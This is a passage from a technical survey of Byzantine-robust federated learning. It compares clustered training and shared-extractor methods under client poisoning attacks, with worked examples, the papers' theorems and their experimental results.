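√(max(1, A²)·(σ²/n_i + σ³/Δ + βσΔ)/T).

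The whole expression, including the part with β, goes to zero as T grows, so attackers slow training but do not keep the error from approaching zero.

Because the group shares its optima, its honest members disagree less and less as training approaches one of them, and attackers can then hide only in the random noise in the honest members' gradients. The clients reduce that noise by computing each gradient from a batch of |B| examples, which turns the attackers' term into βσΔ/√|B|. More rounds alone would not make this term smaller. It vanishes in the theorem because the batch size increases in proportion to the number of rounds.

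With a fixed batch size, the attackers' error does stop falling. In the example above, it would stop at 0.5 for single examples and 0.05 for batches of 100.

Larger batches need more data. If A is at most 1 and the other values are as before, the theorem requires batches of about 640 for 1,000 rounds, so a client that uses each example once needs 640,000 examples. The bound on its squared gradient is then about 0.025. Standard theory for local training on the same examples, one per step, gives a bound of about 1/√640,000, or 0.001. A better choice of batch size would narrow the gap, but the grouped bound would still fall more slowly than the local one as m grows. Both figures are upper bounds that leave out constants, so they do not prove that local training is better. But the theorem does not show that a client with plenty of data gains from joining a group when there are attackers.

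The theorem also requires a very large separation Δ, which must exceed σ/δ by a factor of about max(1, A⁴)·max(1, D²). For strongly convex losses, Werner and colleagues prove that A = 2L/μ and D² = 2(1 + (L/μ)²) always suffice, where L and μ are the upper and lower limits on curvature. If L is ten times μ, A is 20, D² is 202, and the factor is about 32 million. The proof also assumes that β is small compared with δ/A⁴, although the theorem's statement has δ in place of δ/A⁴. Real losses may behave far better than these worst-case values suggest. In a simulated regression with four groups, the measured ratio that A² bounds did not grow during training, and gradients from different groups stayed apart.

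### What the comparison costs

In each round of Federated-Clustering, every client computes a gradient at every other client's model, as in Allouah and colleagues' procedure for studying collaboration levels. The number of messages therefore grows with N², and 300 clients must send 89,700 gradients per round. Attackers also see every honest client's model. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that sharing models and gradients compromises privacy, and leave stronger protection to future work.

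Another version, Momentum-Clustering, needs only N messages per round. Each client sends the server its momentum, a running average of the gradients at its own model, and the server groups the momenta. Momentum changes slowly and is less noisy, so this version doesn't need large batches. But attackers add a term to its bound that shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of rounds, T. With the values from the example, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 0.004 without attackers and about 0.086 with them, and halving the attackers' part would take 16 times as many rounds.

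This version's assumptions are harder to accept because they require the momenta of different groups to stay at least Δ apart in every round. Each client computes its gradients at its own model, so if training succeeds, all the gradients approach zero, and so do the distances between the momenta. The momenta therefore cannot stay Δ apart for as long as the theorem requires. Werner and colleagues pointed out the same problem with the obvious method.

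### Results on digits and photographs

For their main comparison, Werner and colleagues divided the MNIST digits among four groups of 75 clients. In the rotation task, each group's digits were rotated by a different multiple of 90 degrees. In the private-label task, each group used different labels for the same digits. They describe no attackers in either test. "Known groups" means the system was told which clients belong together.

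| Method | Rotation | Private labels |
|---|---|---|
| Local training | 71.3% | 75.2% |
| One shared model | 46.6% | 22.2% |
| Ditto | 62.0% | 61.7% |
| IFCA | 54.6% | 65.4% |
| Federated-Clustering | 75.4% | 77.0% |
| Known groups | 84.7% | 85.1% |

Federated-Clustering was the only method without inside knowledge that beat local training. Ditto's figure is too low for a fair comparison because the researchers fixed its pull strength at 1. They explain that tuning led to a strength of 0, which is equivalent to local training, so a well-tuned Ditto would have scored the same as local training.

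Training with known groups beat local training by 13.4 points in the rotation task, and Federated-Clustering gained 4.1 of those points. With private labels, it gained 1.8 of 9.9 points. A measure to save computation may explain part of the shortfall. In each round, the researchers divided the 300 clients at random into 16 sets and compared gradients only within each set. Each set had about 19 clients, with only about five from any one group. The radius in each set covered the nearest 20% of gradients, so a client learned from about four others per round instead of the 74 others in its group.

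On CIFAR-10 with private labels, four groups of five clients trained a larger network. Federated-Clustering again did better than local training, and Ditto, IFCA and the shared model did worse. The researchers also tried grouping clients only occasionally, with local steps in between. Extra local steps helped early in training, when the groups' gradients were still close together, and made less difference later.

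Federated-Clustering was tested separately against attacks, using private labels on MNIST. There were 50 honest clients in each of the four groups and 200 attackers, half of all participants. The attackers sent either enormous gradients or gradients with the signs reversed. Federated-Clustering reached high accuracy in both cases, while plain averaging of all updates failed badly.

This is weak evidence of robustness. Enormous gradients fall outside any sensible radius, and reversed gradients probably do too when they are large. According to the method's theory, the most harmful attackers stay just inside the radius, but the experiment included none of these. It compared the method only with plain averaging, so it does not show whether clients under attack would have done better training alone. The theorem does not cover the test either, because attackers made up ½ of the clients and each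 group only ⅛.

The private-label task is perhaps informative about attackers too, because to a client in one group, the honest clients in the other three look exactly like attackers who have changed their labels. The client gains from ignoring both, so it does not have to tell them apart.

### IFCA with a robust rule

Tao, Yang and Kulkarni (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning*, kept IFCA's procedure but replaced the average inside each group with the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean. An attacker can join any group and send any vector. Honest clients still choose the model with the lowest loss in every round, so they can correct an early wrong choice, which the three-stage method does not allow.

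The method still depends on where the models start. Each model must begin within ¼·√(μ/L)·Δ of the best model for its group, where Δ is now the smallest distance between the best models of two groups. In the two-client example, the best values are 1 apart and the curvature is constant, so the limit is 0.25. Even when paired with the best values as closely as possible, the starting points −1.5 and 0 are 1 and 0.5 away from them, well outside the limit. Tao and colleagues call this a strict requirement and suggest that clients could first send some information to help choose the starting models.

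For strongly convex losses and a good start, the error of the trimmed-mean version falls to the order of

(β/p)·d/√m + d/√(p·N·m),

where p is the smallest group's share of all clients and m the smallest number of samples that any honest client holds. The attackers' part again shrinks with more data per client. But the theorem requires the server to trim a share of at least about 4β/p from each end of the reports, and this must stay below one half. The attackers' share of all clients can therefore be at most about p/8. This limit allows for all the attackers joining the smallest group.

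The experiments used simulated regressions with 2, 5, 10 or 15 groups, 100 samples per client and 5% attackers. The three-stage method had the smallest error with 20 or 50 parameters but the largest error with more, because trimmed K-means sorts models poorly in many dimensions and the later stages cannot correct its mistakes. Robust IFCA generally did better than IFCA with plain averaging, and every method did worse as the number of groups grew.

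These attackers used a fairly simple strategy. Their data came from regressions with coefficient vectors about three times too long, and they joined whichever group gave them the lowest loss, as an honest client would. The server trimmed 5% from each end, but the theorem would have required about 42% even with two groups, so the good results do not test its guarantee.

### Hiding who belongs to which group

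A client's group can reveal private information. If hospitals fall into groups because their patients have different diseases, the server can tell what a hospital treats from the model it chooses. Secure aggregation would hide this by encoding updates so that the server can read only their sum, but the server then could not compare individual updates and filter out false ones.

In *EBS-CFL* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025), clients choose a group as in IFCA, and the server weights updates as FLTrust does, but with a separate reference update for each group. The server computes these references from a small clean dataset before training starts.

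To keep the updates and groups secret, each client scales its update to length 1 and multiplies it by a secret matrix that depends on its group. It then adds random masks, which cancel out when the server sums the clients' messages. The server uses other encoded keys to apply the weights without reading the updates, and to check that a client has not tampered with the encoding. A separate key distribution centre generates all the keys. The amount of data each client sends grows with the number of groups but not the number of clients.

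The researchers tested the scheme with attackers making up 40% of the clients. Some attackers used label flipping, and others used the Sine attack, which creates harmful updates at a small angle to the honest average. The table gives final accuracy for two values of the Dirichlet parameter, of which 0.1 splits the data more unevenly.

| Method | Label flipping, 0.1 | Label flipping, 0.9 | Sine, 0.1 | Sine, 0.9 |
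|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 38.8% | 41.8% | 12.8% | 43.6% |
| FLTrust | 49.5% | 57.9% | 47.3% | 59.6% |
| IFCA | 48.2% | 49.6% | 12.3% | 41.5% |
| EBS-CFL | 62.1% | 65.9% | 60.6% | 66.7% |

Grouping alone gave no protection against the Sine attack, under which IFCA did no better than plain averaging. Adding a filter for each group improved the result greatly, to 7 to 13 points above FLTrust, which trains a single model. Li, Bao and colleagues attribute part of this lead to their fixed references. FLTrust computes a new reference from the current model in each round, so attackers who distort the model also distort the reference.

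The tests assumed that attackers did not know the references, which the scheme keeps secret. The convergence theorem has no term for attackers and assumes that the clients' weights follow a normal distribution, so only the experiments support the claim of robustness. The experiments did not include local training.

The scheme also depends on trusted data, as FLTrust does, but its requirements are stricter. Before receiving any updates, the server needs clean examples for every group, divided in a way that resembles the real differences between clients. Honest members of a group that nobody anticipated may receive little or no weight, because the group has no reference of its own.

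## Sharing a feature extractor and keeping the output layer private

Clustered federated learning trains dissimilar clients separately, so a small group learns nothing from the others. But two hospitals that look for different diseases in the same kind of scan could share most of a network, because both need it to recognise the same shapes. With a *shared representation*, all clients jointly train one feature extractor, which turns an input into a short list of numbers. Each client then fits its own *private head*, an output layer that turns those numbers into predictions.

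### Who trains which part

Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, proposed the training scheme that later robust methods build on. They call it FedRep. In each round:

1. The server sends the current extractor to some of the clients.
2. Each of these clients holds the extractor fixed and takes many gradient steps on its head.
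3. The client then holds its head fixed and computes an update for the extractor.
4. It sends the server this update and keeps the head to itself.
5. The server merges the updates into a new extractor.

FedRep takes a plain average in step 5, while the robust versions use a rule such as the trimmed mean. An attacker can affect other clients only through the shared extractor. However, no client has a private copy of the extractor, so a client can only refit its head to a corrupted one, whereas in Ditto it could move away from a corrupted global model.

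Sharing the extractor can greatly reduce the data each client needs. For linear regression with d inputs and a few shared features, Collins and colleagues proved that each of N clients needs on the order of d/N + log N examples, compared with d for local training. With 1,000 inputs and 100 clients, that is about 15 examples instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors. A client that joins later has to learn only its own output layer.

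### Why honest updates can agree

With squared loss, a client's gradient for the extractor is a product of factors that include the residual, the difference between prediction and label. If the client's predictions are right, this gradient is zero, whatever its head. Honest clients with very different heads can therefore all compute a zero gradient for the extractor.

Suppose an input x₁ has mean 0 and variance 1. Half of the honest clients have labels equal to x₁, and the other half have labels equal to 3x₁. The best shared model predicts 2x₁. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient with respect to this model's coefficient is +1 for the first group and −1 for the second. If the clients instead share the feature x₁ and use private output layers that multiply it by 1 and 3, all their gradients are zero.

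Before training reaches that point, the shared feature is still a mixture of x₁ and x₂. If the heads fit it as well as they can, the gradients from both kinds of client turn it in the same direction. The gradient from the second kind is nine times as long, so the variance of the honest gradients is 0.64 times the square of their average. Karimireddy and colleagues used a bound of this form to avoid the κG² floor for a shared model, and at this ratio the limit on the attackers' share is 1/(2 + 0.64), or 38%.

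The same argument applies to the phone users who finish a phrase differently, one with "tea" and the other with "coffee". A shared feature extractor with a private output layer for each user can suit both, which no single shared model could do.

### The first proof with attackers

Mishchenko, Gorbunov and colleagues turned this argument into a convergence theorem in *Partially Personalized Federated Learning* (2023). They split a model into shared parameters θ and private parameters. Client i fits its private parameters to the current θ, then computes the gradient F_i(θ) for the shared parameters. The central assumption is that a single θ* makes F_i(θ*) zero for every honest client.

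The server combines the gradients with a robust rule whose squared error is at most cδ times the spread of the honest gradients, where δ is the share of attackers and c is a constant. If δ is small enough, the expected squared distance to θ* shrinks by a constant factor each round, so the error goes to zero despite the attackers. When clients fit their private layers exactly, gradients are exact and there are many clients, the limit on δ is about μ/(2cℓ), where μ measures how strongly each client's gradient points back to θ* and ℓ measures how much the honest gradients differ. For example, if ℓ is ten times μ and c is 1, the limit is about 5% attackers.

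The theorem requires every honest client's own gradient to lead to θ*, so a client that followed only its own gradient would also reach θ*, without exposure to attackers. Mishchenko and colleagues show that attackers need not prevent convergence, but they do not show that a client gains by joining. They leave the statistical benefits of cooperation to future work.

They also leave open how to divide the parameters. They prove that a suitable division always exists, but only by making every useful parameter private, which is local training. The choice of division affected accuracy in a test on recognising landmarks in photographs, without attackers. One shared model reached 51.4%, a private output layer raised this to 55.2%, and small private adjustments throughout the network raised it to 64.9%. With the adjustments, every client fitted its training data perfectly, as the theory assumes.

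### A test with noisy attackers

*Byzantine Resilient Federated Multi-Task Representation Learning* (Le and Moothedath, 2025) added robust aggregation rules to FedRep and tested them with malicious clients. It did not include a convergence proof. In each round, the chosen clients trained their output layers for ten passes over their data and the extractor for one. The server then took the geometric median of the clients' extractors or used Krum to select one. The malicious clients added Gaussian noise to their extractors.

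The table gives average test accuracy. "Classes" is the number of classes each client holds.

| Task | Attackers | No attack | Attack, plain average | Attack, geometric median | Attack, Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 classes | 20 of 100 | 87.7% | 52.1% | 72.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 classes | 20 of 100 | 80.2% | 32.7% | 58.6% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 classes | 100 of 1,000 | 80.8% | 58.2% | 75.9% | 72.8% |
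| FEMNIST, 3 classes | 50 of 150 | 76.6% | 35.3% | 55.3% | 54.1% |

Robust aggregation recovered much of the loss, but the better rule still ended 5 to 21 points below the result without attackers. Random noise is also one of the easier attacks to resist. The choice of rule clearly still matters when heads are private. Krum's robustness coefficient κ is large even with few attackers, and honest extractors trained on limited data still differ.

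Le and Moothedath also froze the finished extractor and trained heads for ten clients that had not taken part. These clients did better with an extractor from robust training than with one from unprotected training. A corrupted extractor therefore also harms clients that join after the attack.

### A bound without a fixed heterogeneity term

Toso and colleagues analysed what limited data and noisy gradients do to this scheme. They assume that client i's data follow

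Y = h_i φ_B(X) + V,

where φ_B is an extractor with p parameters B, h_i is a head that turns r features into q outputs, and V is label noise with mean zero. (This B is unrelated to the B² of earlier sections.) All honest clients have the same true extractor, B*. In each round:

1. Each client draws two fresh batches of m examples.
2. It uses one batch to find the head with the lowest squared error for the current extractor.
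3. It uses the other to estimate the gradient for B with that head, and adds the estimate to its momentum.
4. The server applies an (f, κ)-robust rule to the clients' momenta and moves B a small step.

The separate batches keep errors in the head independent of the noise in the gradient. After T rounds, the squared length of the true average gradient for the extractor, averaged over the rounds, is at most of order

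Δ₀/√T + κ·(s²·p/(m(N − f)) + σ²·max(p, rq)/m) + (κ + κ² + (1 + κ)/(N − f))·σ_g²/√T,

leaving out logarithms.

- **Initialization.** Δ₀ measures how far training starts from the solution, and its effect fades with more rounds.
- **Sampling noise.** The middle part comes from having only m examples per batch. σ² is the variance of the label noise, and s² also includes the size of the predictions. Attackers can exploit the resulting differences between honest gradients, so κ multiplies this part, which shrinks as m grows.
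- **Stochastic gradients.** σ_g² is the variance that arises when clients estimate gradients from part of a batch. With a step size that decreases as 1/√T, this part also fades with more rounds.

With private heads, every term in the bound vanishes as both T and m grow. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, a companion paper by the same four researchers, gives a bound for linear regression with a single shared model. That bound, by contrast, contains κΓ, where Γ is the average squared distance between the true parameters of two honest clients. In the example with labels x₁ and 3x₁, Γ is 2 however much data the clients collect.

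This does not yet show that clients do better than they would by training locally. Toso and colleagues also bound the error of the clients' predictions, but that bound includes the term σ²·max(p, rq)/m with no small factor multiplying it. A client that trained all p + rq parameters alone on m examples would expect an error of about the same order, so the stated bound shows no gain from sharing the extractor. The proof supports a better bound, in which κ multiplies the part with p but not the part with the head's own rq parameters. With few attackers, this bound would favour joining.

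Both versions also assume fresh data in every round. A client uses 2mT examples over training, but the sampling terms shrink only with m. A client working alone could fit its model to all 2mT examples at once.

### Experiments with stronger attacks

Toso and colleagues tested the scheme on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and School Exam, in which each of 139 London schools is a client and the task is to predict exam scores. For CIFAR-10, 100 honest clients each held 500 training images from two classes. In every round the server received updates from 50 honest clients and 5 attackers, so attackers sent 9% of the updates. On School Exam it received updates from 20 honest schools and 5 attackers, which raised the attackers' share to 20%.

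The attackers either copied one honest client (mimic) or sent the honest mean plus 1.5 standard deviations (A Little Is Enough). The server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum or the trimmed mean. The table gives results for the trimmed mean, and the Krum results were close. The School Exam score is mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Task | Attack | One shared model | Private heads |
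|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mimic | 47.2% | 88.5% |
| FEMNIST | Mimic | 70.7% | 92.5% |
| FEMNIST | A Little Is Enough | 73.1% | 92.0% |
| School Exam | Mimic | 0.653 | 0.630 |
| School Exam | A Little Is Enough | 0.767 | 0.632 |

On CIFAR-10, private heads improved accuracy by at least 38 points under either rule and either attack. Most of this gain probably has little to do with attackers, because each private head only has to tell two classes apart. The gap was even larger in Le and Moothedath's test with two classes per client and no attackers, where plain federated averaging reached 40.1% and FedRep 87.7%.

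A test on FEMNIST gives better evidence of robustness. Toso and colleagues fixed the number of mimic attackers at five and varied the number of honest clients per round. With private heads, accuracy stayed near 90% even with ten honest clients, when attackers sent a third of the updates. The shared model was far less accurate than it was without attackers, and its accuracy dropped much further as the number of honest clients fell.

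On School Exam, the benefit of private heads depended more clearly on the attack. They reduced the error by only about 3.5% under mimic but by 17% or more under A Little Is Enough. With private heads, the error was almost the same under both attacks.

The experiments do not include local training. Collins and colleagues reported 89.8% for local training on what appears to be the same division of CIFAR-10. That is about one point above the 88.5% that private heads reached under attack, a difference that means little between separate experiments. It is well above the 72.9% and 80.3% in Le and Moothedath's attacked runs with 100 clients and two classes each. For School Exam, the nearest comparison is a predictor that gives every pupil the school's average score. Its error was 0.883, but it ignores everything else known about the pupil, so a model trained on one school's data could do much better.

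Neither attack targeted the division between extractor and head. These scores also cannot reveal a backdoor placed in the shared extractor.

### Honest clients who need different features

All these arguments assume *realizability*, meaning that one extractor, with suitable private heads, fits every honest client. In *Federated Representation Learning in the Under-Parameterized Regime*, Liu, Shen and Yang (2024) studied a setting with no attackers and no such extractor. They argue that the lack of one is common on phones and sensors, which may be too small to hold a network with enough features for every client.

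In an example with the same inputs x₁ and x₂, the extractor produces only one feature, a weighted sum of the two. Forty honest clients have labels 2x₁ + x₂, and another forty have labels 2x₁ − x₂. The best shared feature is x₁, and every client's best head multiplies it by 2, so they all predict 2x₁. Each client has a loss of ½ because none of them can use x₂.

The clients' gradients for the shared feature also differ. When the feature's weights are (1, 0), the gradients are (0, −2) for the first forty clients and (0, +2) for the others, so they average to zero but have a variance of 4. More data will not reduce this variance, and the heads cannot be improved because each is already optimal. The heterogeneity term is therefore present again, with G² = 4.

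If 20 attackers join and copy a client of the first kind, the server receives 60 gradients of the first kind and 40 of the second, so the coordinate-wise median always follows the 60. Training ends with a feature proportional to 2x₁ + x₂. The loss falls to 0 for clients of the first kind but rises from 0.5 to 1.6 for clients of the second kind. With noiseless data, clients of the second kind could have reached a loss of 0 by each training on its own.

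The server cannot rule out the opposite explanation, in which 20 of the 40 are the attackers. That would leave honest groups of 60 and 20, and the best shared feature would be about 17 degrees from x₁. This is the same dilemma as in the ten-client example, with a feature in place of a number.

Two features solve the problem, because the heads (2, 1) and (2, −1) fit every honest client. In general, a linear extractor needs as many features as there are independent directions among the honest clients' true models. But each extra feature adds parameters to every head, and each client must fit its head from its own data. In this example, two features also remove the need for a shared extractor, because the clients could apply their heads directly to x₁ and x₂. Widening the extractor is therefore another way of moving towards local training.

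Honest gradients can agree even when the extractor doesn't suit every client. Suppose that 79 honest clients have labels x₁ and one has labels x₂. The best single feature is x₁. With that feature, the unusual client's best head is 0, which makes its gradient for the extractor 0 too. All the honest gradients then agree, although this client's model always predicts 0. Liu and colleagues use a similar example, in which clients have perpendicular true models, to show that the best single feature may suit only one of them.

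FLUTE tries to find the features that matter most across clients, partly by letting the server adjust all the clients' output layers together with the shared extractor. Using it against attackers would weaken the separation that protects private output layers, because malicious clients could send false output layers as well as false updates to the extractor.

### Heads that do not fit exactly

Toso and colleagues assume that every client finds the best head for its batch in every round. In the example with labels x₁ and 3x₁, suppose the shared feature is exactly x₁ but a client with labels 3x₁ stops training its head at 2.7. Its gradient for the extractor is 2.7 × (2.7 − 3) = −0.81 instead of 0. Clients that stop at different stages will have different gradients even though the extractor is perfect, and attackers can hide malicious updates among these differing honest ones.

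This assumption is probably the easiest to relax. A linear head with squared loss has an exact solution that takes little computation. Mishchenko and colleagues also proved that training without attackers converges when the private parts are inexact, and the number of local steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Toso and colleagues leave the case with attackers to future work.

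### How much data and how few attackers

The theorem requires batches large enough for each client to measure how its r features vary together. Each batch needs at least about 16C²r² examples times a logarithm, where C is an unspecified constant, because the largest squared length of a client's feature vector is at least r times the variance in its weakest direction. The CIFAR-10 network had 64 features. With 50 honest clients, 100 rounds, a 5% chance of failure and C = 1, each batch would need about a million examples, but each client had 500.

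The bound is not very informative at that scale. The extractor's layers have about 300,000 parameters, assuming the convolutions add no padding. Even with all 500 images in each batch and the smallest possible κ for 5 attackers among 55 clients, the sampling term κσ²p/m would be about 68σ².

The limit on κ is just as strict. For 64 features and ten classes, the condition requires κ to be at most about C_κ/41,000, where C_κ is another unspecified constant. If C_κ is 1, a single attacker would violate the condition in any federation of fewer than about 41,000 clients. In the experiments, κ was at least 0.11.

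These conditions are sufficient for the proof, but the scheme worked well in tests that appear to violate them by a wide margin, so they may reflect the method of proof more than any real limit. For regression with one shared model, the companion paper found that larger batches could replace a limit on κ. Toso and colleagues leave open whether larger batches could also do this with private heads.

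For classification, each client's most likely class must also be more probable than the next by a margin γ for every input. A trained model then disagrees with the best possible classifier at a rate of at most 2/γ² times the squared prediction error, a factor of 50 when γ = 0.2. Ambiguous inputs, where two classes are almost equally likely, make the guarantee useless.

### Diverse clients and a start near the truth

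Clients can learn a feature only if some of them use it. If every honest head gives a feature zero weight, no honest gradient constrains the parameters that compute it, and attackers can change them freely. Toso and colleagues therefore require that any small change to the true extractor, with the heads held fixed, would change the predictions of some honest clients. This is weaker than Mishchenko and colleagues' requirement that each client's own gradient lead to the solution, because the clients only need to cover the features together.

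A further condition is harder to accept, because the theory proves that the trained extractor gets closer to one particular B*, and in an ordinary network B* is not unique. Doubling every feature and halving every head leaves all predictions unchanged. If training starts at a slightly rescaled copy of B*, the refitted heads are already perfect, all true gradients are zero, and nothing moves the extractor towards B*.

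The theorem avoids this contradiction by requiring client diversity to outweigh the effect of refitting the heads. That requirement fails in the simplest cases. For the single feature x₁ with heads of 1 and 3, the measure of diversity is 5 but must be at least 72. The networks in the experiments allow the same rescaling, so the theorem does not cover them either. Mishchenko and colleagues' robust theorem also requires a unique θ*, which suits models that add a shared part to a private part better than models that multiply features by a head.

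The basic argument still holds despite this problem, because honest clients have small residuals under any extractor that fits them all, whether or not it is rescaled. A better theorem would use a measure of whether the extractor has found the right set of features, regardless of their scale or how it mixes them. Collins and colleagues used such a measure for linear models without attackers.

Toso and colleagues also assume that training starts close to B* and stays close in every round. Starting from a good pretrained extractor might make the first assumption reasonable. The second is more concerning in a robustness proof, because an attacker may be trying to push the extractor away from B*.

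## Can attackers take over a small group?

When all clients depend on a shared feature extractor, attackers can target every client through it. Clustered training instead gives each of K groups its own model, so fewer clients depend on each one. This helps if the attackers end up in a separate group, but they may instead join an honest group and outnumber its members.

### The case for isolation

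Sattler, Müller, Wiegand and Samek examined the first possibility in *On the Byzantine Robustness of Clustered Federated Learning* (2020). Their method groups clients by the direction of their updates. Honest clients with similar data pull the model in similar directions, while an attacker who wants to ruin the model has to pull it in a different direction. Comparing updates should therefore separate attackers from honest clients, just as it separates honest groups from each other. Fraunhofer HHI, the German research institute behind the study, claims on its *Federated Learning* page that the method reliably detects Byzantine clients and removes them from training by placing them in different groups.

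With one model per group, the server does not have to decide which group is malicious, because honest clients never use the attackers' model. Attackers may also stand out. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *EnCAgg* that malicious gradients usually differ more from honest ones than honest ones do from each other, and that malicious gradients tend to be more similar to each other.

Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, tested this kind of grouping as a filter for a single shared model. The server measures the distance between two updates as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It starts with every update in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance, until two groups remain. It then averages the updates in the larger group and discards the rest.

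The test had 20 clients, five of them attackers. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when clients sent one gradient per round. The uneven data splits came from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1. In the last column, the server also shortened any update longer than the median length of all updates so far.

| Attack | Plain average, identical data | Grouping, identical data | Plain average, uneven data | Grouping, uneven data | Grouping with clipping, uneven data |
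|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 81.8% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 76.8% |
| Label flipping | 75.9% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.4% | 64.5% |
| Sign flipping | 57.6% | 61.9% | 26.5% | 24.8% | 52.4% |
| A Little Is Enough | 10.0% | 77.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 16.8% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20.3% |

Grouping almost completely stopped the A Little Is Enough attack when clients had identical data, but with uneven data it did no better than plain averaging against any attack. A likely reason is that honest updates then point in many directions, so the split can separate honest clients from each other and leave attackers in the larger group. Cosines also don't measure an update's length, so an attacker who gets into that group can send an enormous update. Clipping limits the length, which probably explains why it helped so much against sign flipping.

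This is a harder test than Sattler and colleagues' method was designed for. The filter regroups clients in every round using noisy gradients, whereas their method groups clients only after the shared model has stopped improving. However, attackers also take part in the training before that point, and large enough false updates could keep the shared model from ever converging.

### How many attackers a group can withstand

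Now suppose that attackers can choose which group to join. A group of n_i honest clients loses its majority once n_i attackers join it. If there are K honest groups of equal size, each has (N − f)/K members. Even if all f attackers join the same group, its honest members stay in the majority as long as

f < (N − f)/K, or equivalently f/N < 1/(K + 1).

The limit on the attackers' share of all clients is 1/2 with one honest group, 1/3 with two and 1/9 with eight. Suppose there are 100 clients, made up of 20 attackers and eight honest groups of ten. If the attackers all join one group, they are 20 of its 30 members. They would then control the group's median or trimmed mean, although the same rule could have protected a single model shared by all clients, because attackers are a fifth of the total.

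If accuracy falls from 90% to 10% in the captured group and stays at 90% in the other seven, the mean over honest clients is still 80%.

When groups differ in size, the smallest one limits how many attackers the defence can tolerate. In a federation of 100 clients, if three attackers join a group of three honest hospitals, honest clients are no longer a majority of that group.

Attackers can do serious damage to a group before they become a majority of it. For a group with n honest members and a attackers, the smallest possible robustness coefficient κ is a/(n − a). If the 20 attackers spread evenly across the groups, this minimum is 1/3 in every group, the same as for the whole federation. Grouping then doesn't raise this minimum, and it lowers the error floor because G² is smaller within each group. But if nine attackers join a group with ten honest members, κ is at least 9. For that group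 to have a lower floor than the shared model, its G² would have to be less than 1/27 of the federation's.

This arithmetic depends on the server treating all members of a group alike and on attackers being able to pass as members. With IFCA, they can do so easily, because clients choose their own group and the server does not check the choice. When the server compares updates, attackers have to send something that resembles an honest update, which limits the harm they can do. The attackers in the test by Werner and colleagues sent updates that did not resemble honest ones, which is probably why training succeeded even though half of all clients were attackers, far above the limit of 1/5 for four groups.

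Tao and colleagues proved a limit for the robust version of IFCA that is much stricter than a simple majority. With eight equal groups, it allows only about one attacker in 65 clients, compared with one in nine for a majority. Honest clients sometimes choose the wrong group, and the proof relies on only a quarter of a group's honest members choosing correctly. A group that should have ten honest members might therefore have only two or three to oppose the attackers.

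Neither paper tested attackers who all join one small group.

### Attacks on the grouping itself

Attackers do not need a majority in any group if they can make the server sort honest clients wrongly. Vo, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks with Limited Byzantine Clients in Clustered Federated Learning*, tested this on two clustered training schemes, FL+HC and PACFL. Their attacks first make the server put clients with different data in the same group, then widen the gap between what each client needs and its group's average.

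The attacks harmed up to 54% of clients and lowered accuracy by as much as 48%. Attackers who controlled only 0.1% of the clients harmed about 4% of clients, or roughly 40 for every attacker. The attackers didn't need to know anything about the defence or the honest clients.

The majority limit offers no protection here, because it assumes honest clients are already in the right groups, and a wrongly formed group can harm its members even without an attacker.

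Vo and colleagues also combined FL+HC with existing defences: with FLTrust, which uses trusted server data, and with FLAME, which clusters updates to find suspicious ones. The attacks still harmed up to 38% of clients, with accuracy losses of 18 to 38%. These are the worst results, not typical ones, but they contradict the claim that grouping reliably isolates attackers.

Other recent work attacks or criticises clustering as a filter for one shared model. These results are only indirect evidence about clustered training, but the assumptions that fail are similar:

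- **Similar updates are safe.** Li, Ngai and Voigt designed an attack on their own clipped version of grouping, in which malicious updates stay similar enough to honest ones to remain in the largest group. The more the honest groups differ from each other, the more freedom these attackers have.
- **The largest group is honest.** Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out that attackers can form the largest group if they are numerous enough. If the server always makes two groups and discards the smaller one, it also throws away honest updates in rounds without an attack.
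- **Dense groups are honest.** Some servers look for tightly packed updates instead of fixing the number of groups. Zhang, Yang and colleagues note that honest updates may be scattered, while coordinated attackers can form a dense group that the server trusts.
- **Attackers act independently.** Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, tested attackers who coordinate through a server of their own and know which defence they face. MUD-HoG, a defence that judges clients by their past gradients, assumes attackers who do not collude. On MNIST, the coordinated attack reduced accuracy under this defence from 92.6% to 9.2%.

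Shaaban and colleagues also propose a countermeasure that checks whether each client's updates are consistent with its earlier ones. It identified the malicious clients and restored accuracy to about 90% within a few rounds. They tested it against their own attack on a shared model, so it may not work against attackers who interfere with how clients are sorted into groups.

### Starting from the client's own gradient

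A client can avoid a group vote by comparing other updates with its own gradient, which no attacker can change. In Werner and colleagues' threshold clustering, each client starts from its own gradient and ignores updates outside a radius τ.

Suppose that in the earlier group of ten honest clients and 20 attackers, the honest clients have identical gradients, the attackers all send the same false gradient, and all other groups lie far outside the radius. The false gradient counts only if it lies within τ of the honest client's own. If it does, the client's estimate settles at the average of the 30 gradients inside the radius, so it moves by at most 20/30 of τ. At that maximum, training stalls where the honest gradient has length 0.67τ, short of the best model. With a median, the attackers could have moved the model anywhere.

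Attackers who send different values can push the estimate further. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes the group has far fewer attackers than honest members. Still, a large but limited error is much better than losing control of the model.

Every client requests a gradient from every other client, so the same 20 attackers can send a different false gradient to each of the 80 honest clients and attack all eight groups at once. The majority calculation does not account for this drawback of the method.

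Small groups also learn more slowly. Each pass of the clustering closes a fraction of the gap to the group's average equal to the group's share of all clients. A group with half of the clients closes 90% of the gap in four passes, while one with a tenth of them needs 22. The smaller group's gradients must also be about five times as far from the others' for the proof to apply. A narrower radius would limit attackers more, but it would exclude more honest members, and a group of ten can lose only a few.

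### Making the groups larger

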